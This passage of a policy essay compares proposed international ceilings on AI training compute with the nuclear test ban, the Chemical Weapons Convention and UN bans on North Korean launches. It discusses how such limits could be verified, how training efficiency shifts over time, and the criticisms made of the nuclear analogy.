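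The more widely people use a technology, the more useful work a purpose-blind rule forbids. Vaynman and Volpe's theory does not cover this drawback. High integration therefore also weakens the case for such a rule in two ways, because inspections expose more secrets and the ban sacrifices more benefits.

### Monitoring and secrecy

Daley, a Canadian professor and his university's chief AI officer, examines an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. This is less strict than a ceiling, since a declared run could be any size, but the monitoring problem is much the same.

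His main worry is that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Suppose a laboratory sends only brief reports confirming that each run complied. Over a year, the timing of the reports may show how often it experiments, and records of idle chips may show how reliable its computers are. A rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Fearing this, the laboratory's government would release less information. The other government would then be less sure that nobody was cheating and would ask for more access, making the first government more worried about spying.

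Daley's remedy, "filterability", is to design the reports so that proof of compliance is separate from everything else, and to let the inspected country check what the monitors have collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley says it is still conjecture whether the method would work against a hostile government.

How much uncertainty is acceptable is a political question that instruments cannot settle. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected a judgement about the risk of missing a test, and the treaty signed that summer left out underground explosions. Opponents of a complete ban could also point to decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but how easy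 it was to use depended on geology and engineering, and each side stressed the assumptions that suited it. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every conceivable evasion as proof that the agreement could not be verified.

The later history of nuclear testing is more encouraging. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out monitoring methods, which the 1996 treaty then adopted. Daley thinks that would take too long for AI and recommends short rounds of joint testing.

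Even so, a rule that ignores purpose eases Daley's problem. Inspectors would want the training data, the code and copies of the model to judge a run's purpose, and these are a developer's most valuable secrets. They could start with the chips, the connections between them and how long they ran if they only had to judge its size. The test ban had the same advantage, because seismic monitoring didn't require inspecting warheads. MIRI's draft gives up part of this advantage by having inspectors examine the code and data of medium-sized runs.

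Early detection matters more for AI training than for nuclear testing. After an illegal nuclear test, a country still has to build and deploy its weapons, so other governments have some time to respond. A developer can copy a model as soon as an illegal training run is complete, so monitors would have to catch the run while it was still going on.

### What governments would give up

Governments banned peaceful nuclear explosions after two large programmes had spent decades looking for uses and found few worth the trouble. Governments considering a limit on AI training would have to act while the benefits of training were still growing.

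A ceiling on AI training could prevent advances in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) guesses that the model was either GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sells as a general model, or an internal one that shared its pre-training. Either would almost certainly have been far above MIRI's ceiling, which GPT-4 had already passed in 2023. In medicine, a ceiling would reduce both benefits and risks because, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb*, a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve poison.

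Limiting AI training would sacrifice less than banning AI, because people could keep using the models they already have. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would also think the loss worth accepting. But the 1996 ban on peaceful nuclear explosions is poor evidence that governments would accept it, because almost none of them wanted what they gave up.

The NPT is better evidence because many governments gave up nuclear explosives while some engineers still expected great things from them. They did so partly in return for the promised explosion service. Several AI proposals contain a similar bargain. Hatz describes two, "Chips for Peace" and "NPT+", that would limit who may develop advanced AI and share some of its benefits.

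Such a promise would be easier to keep for AI, because a company can run a model on its own computers and answer requests from anywhere without handing the model over. Brazil's objection to depending on a supplier's goodwill would still apply. The supplier would also have to decide which requests to refuse, so it would have to judge users' purposes even if the limits on training ignored purpose.

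### A number that drifts

A kiloton is the same amount of energy whoever releases it, so the 150-kiloton limit allowed explosions of the same size in 1990 as in 1974. A fixed amount of training compute, however, produces a more capable model every year, because developers find better data and methods.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure this by training small models with different combinations of public training methods and public data from between 2019 and 2025, then testing them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, or roughly 1.9 times as efficient each year.

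At that rate, a ceiling meant to hold capability steady would have to fall by almost half every year. A ceiling that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²² after five years. It would then be illegal to train the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier, which took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and is within the reach of a small company. The estimate is rough, because Patel and Han's largest runs used a hundred-thousandth of the compute that MIRI's ceiling allows, and progress may be faster or slower at large scale.

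The pace can also change suddenly. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The same measurement can be expressed as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is choosing:

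perplexity = e^loss

Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by about 2 per cent a year and was now falling by about 14 per cent.

The figures do not show how much of this a compute ceiling would have prevented, because loss falls both when developers use more compute and when they use it better. In gw's view, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pre-training, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the acceleration came partly from that backlog and may not last. It still took only months, and governments rarely amend treaties that quickly.

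One response is to limit loss instead of compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a common measure for safety standards. Developers would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only when they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Like a compute ceiling, a loss limit would apply whatever the purpose of training, but it would also account for better data and methods. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks loss is a much better measure than compute alone for that reason.

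But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, and a limit on loss would push developers to do more of it. Inspectors measuring loss would also have to test the model itself on text that nobody had used to train it, whereas they can estimate compute from the hardware.

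Daley accepts compute as a measure for now, because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of power and leaves evidence before the model is finished. He doesn't expect the measure to keep working, because some models become more capable without new training when they spend longer reasoning about an answer.

Nuclear negotiators faced a milder form of this problem in 1995, when delegates objected to allowing even tiny explosions because they thought American designers could learn more from them than anyone else could. A compute ceiling would similarly favour the developers who get the most from each operation, who are likely to be those already in the lead.

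### Why AI has no zero

Governments could ban even the smallest nuclear explosions because no part of the economy needed them. Students, hospitals and small firms train AI models every day, so a limit on training has to allow training below some threshold.

A compute limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP does not correspond to any physical change, since a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP produces much the same model as one of 0.9 × 10²⁴. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that even one old, simple nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception. But nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so a limit meant to prevent it would need a large margin of safety and would forbid many harmless runs.

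Developers could also divide a large run among several companies or countries, and Daley asks how a treaty should add up the parts. In 1976 negotiators solved a similar problem by counting charges as one group if they went off within five seconds and lay close enough together. An AI treaty could likewise count all the computation that contributes to one set of parameters. Inspectors would then have to trace where the parameters came from, which is harder than timing an explosion.

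### Countries already ahead

A ceiling that covered every government and company would treat them more equally than the NPT treats states, but its effects could still be unequal. The test ban applied to everyone, yet the United States kept what it had learned from more than a thousand explosions. If the ceiling were set below today's best models, the companies that had trained those models would keep them, and a latecomer could not legally catch up.

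Latecomers would lose less than states without nuclear weapons did, because anyone can download a good open model. But they would stay behind the leaders for as long as the treaty lasted. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues on the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected that plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers were each vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop other countries from catching up.

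Daley sees an obstacle on the leader's side too, since a country that expects a lasting and decisive advantage in AI has little reason to accept monitoring. The prospects for monitoring are better if neither country is confident that a lead would last.

### Exceptions that people would use

The test ban allows a peaceful nuclear explosion only through a process that any determined member can block. Governments could accept this because they did not expect to use the process. Under an AI treaty, drug companies, carmakers and scientists would constantly ask for permission to train models. Giving every country a veto would produce a near-total ban, which would stop useful work too. A majority vote would let more of that work go ahead, but countries would again have to judge requests by their purpose.

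Officials could avoid some of this by approving narrow subjects, such as weather, instead of purposes. But that would not help with general models, which would account for most of the demand.

### What the critics compare

Critics of the nuclear comparison are usually thinking of power stations. Klyman and Piliero, who found "hard lines" in nuclear technology but none in AI, explain in their Bulletin article that a country can run reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. The United States seeks nuclear energy agreements on this basis with nearly 50 countries.

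No clear line separates a peaceful nuclear explosive from a bomb, so explosions are a closer comparison for AI training than nuclear power is. Even for power, the line between civilian and military use is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest. India had a civilian reason to separate plutonium, and Vaynman and Volpe rate the two uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish. The line is clear only in countries that buy their fuel rather than make it.

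The reply answers only one of the criticisms. Horowitz and Kahn also argue that suppliers can keep plutonium and enriched uranium from other countries much more easily than computer chips, which smugglers already move in large numbers and which more countries may learn to make. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, add that inspectors can detect tiny traces of nuclear material, while AI is essentially software. Both points apply to explosions as much as to reactors. The objection that AI has far more uses also applies, and it is stronger when AI is compared with explosions, because nuclear excavation supplied almost nothing, while nuclear power supplies a modest share of the world's energy.

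Afina and Lewis also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Models have since become able to carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, which is evidence of serious danger, though not of extinction. Diplomats in the 1960s, by contrast, already agreed that a nuclear explosion could destroy a city.

Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even where a policy does not transfer, because we can learn from why it fails.

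The critics mostly prefer rules about behaviour or products. Horowitz and Kahn recommend international standards, and Afina and Lewis suggest something like the American drug regulator. Klyman and Piliero point to the Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea, which restricts what warships do near each other but not the ships themselves. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating behaviour where a technology is in the dead zone, but warn that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for an influence campaign, but it would not help against a model that was dangerous as soon as it was trained.

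Klyman and Piliero also suggest adapting the sea agreement's advance warnings to large training runs. Although they criticize the nuclear comparison, their rule would be much like the one Daley examines and would apply whatever a run's purpose.

### Chemical weapons and North Korean rockets

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, three years before the test ban, and unlike the test ban it makes exceptions for peaceful purposes. It treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, but factories can lawfully use it to make plastics. The convention also lets police use tear gas against rioters but bans its use as a method of warfare.

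Vaynman and Volpe judge that military and civilian uses of chemical technology are hard to tell apart, and that civilian industry uses the technology very widely. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections. They attribute this partly to the narrow military role of chemical weapons, which meant that inspections exposed few other military secrets. Companies still pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets.

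The reference to quantities gives inspectors something to measure. If a plastics plant makes phosgene, inspectors can check whether it has used up a matching amount of the gas. After the First World War, by contrast, the victorious powers told inspectors in Germany to separate machinery for general use from machinery meant for weapons. The inspectors found this distinction hard to apply because many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods.

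AI training resembles the German factories more than the plastics plant. Using a model does not consume it, so inspectors could not total what had gone to civilian customers and look for a shortfall. They could apply something like the quantity test to narrow models, by checking whether the data and compute fitted the stated subject, but almost any data and any amount of compute would fit a general model.

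The Chemical Weapons Convention weakens the case for treating the test ban as the natural model for AI. Peaceful and military uses were hard to tell apart for both chemicals and nuclear explosions, but the chemical industry was enormous, while peaceful explosions had almost no customers. Governments kept a purpose test for chemicals, where a ban regardless of purpose would have been very expensive. In that respect AI is closer to chemicals, although it lacks the features that help inspectors check what chemicals are used for.

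The UN ban on North Korean launches that use ballistic missile technology is a purpose-blind rule that forbids something valuable. North Korea launched a satellite on 7 February 2016, a month after a nuclear test. The two events prompted the Security Council's Resolution 2270, according to Philipp's *States Adopt New North Korea Sanctions* (2016). The resolution, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2016), repeats the existing ban and forbids other countries to help with such launches, "even if characterized as a satellite launch".

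The ban on satellite launches makes sense even if the launches really are meant to put satellites into orbit. Each one tests engines and guidance that a long-range missile also needs, and a country that has made few launches learns a great deal from each. The United States reasoned the same way about a country's first nuclear explosion. By the 1970s the superpowers could accept each other's space rockets because missiles had become easy to recognise and both countries already knew how to build them.

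But this rule applies to one country. The council adopted the resolution by 15 votes to none (UN Security Council, 2016), and several of the governments that voted for it launch satellites. They gave up nothing, so the vote is weak evidence of whether powerful states would accept a burdensome limit on their own work, whatever its purpose. The ban also did not ensure obedience, since the council objected in the same resolution to repeated missile launches that breached earlier ones.

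Under the same resolution, whether ordinary trade is allowed depends on its purpose. The resolution bars selling North Korea any item, except food and medicine, that could directly contribute to its armed forces' operations. A government may still allow a sale that it finds to be exclusively for humanitarian or livelihood purposes, as long as North Korea will not use the goods to raise revenue and the government tells the council's sanctions committee in advance.
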